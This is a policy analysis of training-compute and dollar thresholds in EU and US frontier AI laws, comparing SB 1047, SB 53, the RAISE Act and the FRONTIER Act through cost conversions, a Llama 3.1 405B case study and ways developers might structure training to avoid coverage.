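*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new vote on the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

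Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise with frontier training compute, which has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, a threshold of 1e25 operations set in 2023 would be about 7e26 in 2026. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability should fall as training methods improve. At the commonly quoted improvement rate of 2.8 times a year, the same threshold would fall to about 5e23 by 2026. The Act's definition fits the first purpose, because "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Someone worried about what a model could help people do has more reason to prefer the second.

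### How American texts mix their measures

American texts start from a line ten times higher, 1e26 operations, and most add a test in dollars. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, traces the high line to an executive order by President Biden, which his successor has since revoked. (CSIS describes the unit as operations per second, but the laws count a total. A machine that did 1e26 operations per second would need about 100 billion H100s.)

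California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 1e26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the bill would also have set fines as a percentage of computing cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, 10% of the cost would be $7.7 million at 2024 rents but about $3–5 million on an amortised basis, so a law like this needs to define cost for its penalties as well as for its threshold.

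New York's first version had more dollar tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered two kinds of model:

- models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million
- models distilled from one of those, at a compute cost above $5 million

"Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average published American cloud prices when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". The main duties fell on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on such models. Any developer that had trained a model of the first kind had already spent that much, so the test made a difference only for developers that had trained only distilled models.

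California replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 1e26 operations but drops the one based on computing cost. All developers above that threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The National Law Review notes that these obligations are now in effect.

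New York then copied California's approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier version and replaces its dollar tests, including the one for distilled models, with California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue above $500 million.

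The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, adds a test of how much a company spends on developing AI.

| Text | Status | Operations | Test in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 1e26 | Computing cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, first version | Replaced | 1e26 | Computing cost above $100 million, or $5 million for a distilled model |
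| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | 1e26 | Company revenue above $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | 1e26 | Company revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 1e26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |

None of the American definitions gives a method of counting or a margin of error, and they leave open some questions that the European guidelines answer. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a small company fine-tuning a 1e26-FLOP open-weight model has to count the original developer's operations as its own. The revenue test would still exempt it from the heavier duties.

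### Why export controls limit chips instead

American export controls apply to a chip's specifications because they have to take effect before anyone trains a model. An exporter knows which chips it is selling, but not whether the buyer will use 10,000 of them for one large training run, for many small runs or to run models for customers.

The October 2023 rules multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either its 16-bit peak (989 × 16) or its 8-bit peak (1,979 × 8). That is more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

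A limit on each chip doesn't limit total compute, since a buyer can use more chips or run them for longer. Chip makers can also design around the exact specification. The earlier 2022 rules also limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links but not the arithmetic in the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3.

### Converting $100 million into operations

A threshold in computing cost converts into operations like any other budget. At $2 an hour, $100 million rents 50 million H100-hours. At a 16-bit peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, that is enough for 7.1e25 FLOP. The 1e26 operations in the American texts would cost $140 million at the same price and utilisation. The table gives results for other prices and chips, all at 40% utilisation.

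| Chip, price and number format | What $100 million buys | What 1e26 FLOP costs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3.05 (early 2023), 16-bit | 4.7e25 FLOP | $214 million |
| H100 at $2.00, 16-bit | 7.1e25 FLOP | $140 million |
| H100 at $1.70 (October 2025), 16-bit | 8.4e25 FLOP | $119 million |
| H100 at $2.40 (April 2026), 16-bit | 5.9e25 FLOP | $169 million |
| B200 at $3.68 (April 2026), 16-bit | 8.8e25 FLOP | $113 million |
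| H100 at $2.00, 8-bit | 1.4e26 FLOP | $70 million |

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered a model only if its training exceeded both 1e26 FLOP and $100 million. In the 16-bit rows, any run of 1e26 FLOP already costs more than $100 million, so the operations threshold determines whether a model is covered. In the 8-bit row, the dollar threshold does. A run of 1.2e26 FLOP would be covered in 16-bit numbers, where it costs about $168 million, but not in 8-bit numbers, where it costs about $84 million.

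The calculated cost of training also depends on which prices the law uses. The first RAISE Act used average published prices, which are usually higher than what large customers pay. At the $2.65 an hour that Spheron listed for an H100 in November 2026, 1e26 FLOP would cost $186 million.

### How the two lines drift apart

If the amount of computing per dollar grows 1.38 times a year, the historical rate for AI hardware, the two lines change places after a little over a year:

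| Years from now | What $100 million buys | What 1e26 FLOP costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1e25 FLOP | $140 million |
| 1 | 9.8e25 FLOP | $102 million |
| 3 | 1.9e26 FLOP | $53 million |
| 5 | 3.6e26 FLOP | $28 million |

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold in operations covers cheaper and cheaper projects, and after five years a company with $28 million could cross it. A fixed threshold in dollars continues to cover only expensive projects, but it exempts runs that use more and more computing. Requiring a run to exceed both thresholds protects small developers, because their runs can stay below the dollar threshold even when computing is cheap enough for them to exceed the operations threshold.

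The drift is uneven and can reverse. Between October 2025 and April 2026, rising rents cut the H100 compute that $100 million would buy by 29%. Two identical runs that started six months apart could have fallen on different sides of a dollar threshold.

Reinforcement learning also makes the two thresholds diverge, but in the opposite direction to cheaper chips, because a threshold in operations is much more lenient toward this kind of training than one in dollars. In the earlier example of a run that spends most of its chip-hours writing text, overall utilisation was 14%. At that rate, $100 million buys only 2.5e25 FLOP, and reaching 1e26 would cost about $400 million.

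### Llama 3.1 405B against each line

Llama is a useful test case because its training compute, 3.8e25 FLOP, falls between the European and American thresholds. This comparison considers only compute, not the dates from which each law applies.

| Line | Llama 3.1 405B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 1e25 FLOP | 3.8e25 FLOP | Above, by a factor of 3.8 |
| American texts: 1e26 operations | 3.8e25 FLOP | Below, at 38% of the line |
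| SB 1047 and first RAISE Act: $100 million | $77 million at $2.50 an hour | Below |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: $500 million of revenue | Meta's revenue is far higher | Above |

The Austrian regulator RTR also puts Llama at about 3.8e25 FLOP, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. None of the American texts in the earlier table covers Llama, because their dollar tests apply only once a model has reached 1e26 operations. A rule based only on revenue would cover Meta whatever the size of its models.

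The result of the cost test is less certain. Llama would have cost $100 million at $3.24 an hour, and some one-year contracts in early 2023 were more expensive. If the test had used the purchase price of the cluster, about $655 million, the cost would have been more than six times the threshold. The amortised cost would have been far below it.

### The case for counting operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* is the best-known defence of compute thresholds. They argue that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, that developers can calculate it before training, and that using less of it to avoid regulation usually means settling for a weaker model. A threshold also spares most small developers, because very large runs are expensive. They recommend using thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer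 look, then choosing precautions based on tests of what each model can do.

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Developers can estimate a training run's operations in advance because they reserve chips long before it starts, and the count doesn't depend on market prices. Revenue is at least as easy to determine, since the law uses the previous year's figure. The cost of compute is harder to determine because prices vary. The middle half of prices for one-year H100 contracts ranged from $2.10 to $2.70 per chip-hour in April 2026, so a run of 45 million chip-hours would cost between about $95 million and $122 million.

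The main weakness of counting operations is that outsiders have trouble verifying the counts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model reaches SB 53's line and that the line is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models that the law covers. Brookings must be wrong about the distance, because Llama was within a factor of 2.6 of the line in 2024. It is almost certainly wrong about the number of models too, because Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is above the line. But nobody can confirm the count of three without figures that most developers keep secret. A regulator that can demand chip-hour logs is much better placed to check it.

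### Objections and ways around the line

Critics doubt that the number of operations used to train a model tracks its danger closely enough. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. California's legislature partly accepted this point in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future and could need another law.

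Heim and Koessler would reply that a first filter can miss some models as long as regulators have other ways to find them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 1e25 FLOP. The American definitions in the table have no equivalent, so the objection is stronger against them.

A developer could also try to stay below the line by arranging the work differently.

Suppose a developer splits a training run into two stages of 7e25 FLOP each, with a pause between them. The EU and SB 53 both count the total of 1.4e26. Under the first RAISE Act, the developer could have argued that only the second stage was the "final training run". At $2 per GPU-hour, that stage would have cost $98 million, just under the limit. Splitting the work between two companies is harder to regulate, and the EU's one-third rule is the clearest attempt to do so.

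In distillation, a small student model can gain much of a large teacher model's capability by training on text the teacher generates. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8e24 FLOP, and generating those tokens with a teacher that has 400 billion active parameters takes another 8e24. The European rule counts both, for a total of 9.8e24, just below its threshold of 1e25. If the teacher had generated 12 trillion tokens and the developer had discarded a sixth of them, the total would be 1.14e25, above the threshold. So the rule catches some distillation even though it leaves out the teacher's training. It works badly when the teacher belongs to a competitor that keeps its parameter count secret, because the developer can't count the teacher's operations. New York's original $5 million test avoided this problem because it counted only the student's cost,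 but the amendment removed that test.

A model that writes ten times as much reasoning before it answers uses about ten times as many operations per answer, and it may solve problems it would otherwise fail. Its training total stays the same, so it can become more capable without getting any closer to a legal threshold that counts only training. Counting the operations used to answer questions as well wouldn't help much, because a popular chatbot would exceed any such threshold by answering easy questions. Testing the model with a generous allowance for reasoning addresses the problem more directly, but only for models that already exceed the training threshold.

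### Thresholds based on the company

Some proposals apply the threshold to the developer instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest basing it on a characteristic of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. A company's risky activities go beyond training one model, and its total spending is hard to hide by splitting runs or distilling models. Such a rule would also cover a company that used its compute for reinforcement learning or long reasoning instead of pre-training.

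Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it is a weaker indicator of what a company is building. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 targets developers with an extraordinarily large amount of compute and over $500 million in revenue. A start-up that raises billions of dollars but sells nothing would have only the law's lighter duties, even if it trained the world's largest model. Meta, however, meets the revenue threshold because of its advertising.

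The FRONTIER Act is meant to close this gap by lowering the revenue test to $50 million over three years and adding the $1 billion test for development spending. It counts money "paid or incurred" whether the company records it as an expense at once or spreads it over several years. The bill would therefore count the full $6 billion for xAI's Colossus data centre, or whatever part was for developing AI, regardless of depreciation.

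Disputes are likely over that last condition. The definition covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation but does not mention serving customers, and companies use the same chips for development and for serving customers. This ambiguity hardly matters for the largest developers. The bill puts extra duties on "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of development spending over 36 months. Anthropic spent at least $7.1 billion on training, research and internal use in just the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so it almost certainly qualifies. DeepSeek might be near the lower threshold of $1 billion if SemiAnalysis is right about its servers, but V4-Pro would not bring it under the bill, because the model's training compute of about 1e25 FLOP is far below the 1e26 threshold.

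The bill lets officials raise its limits as training becomes cheaper or more efficient, but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with 1e25 FLOP, Congress would have to change the law.
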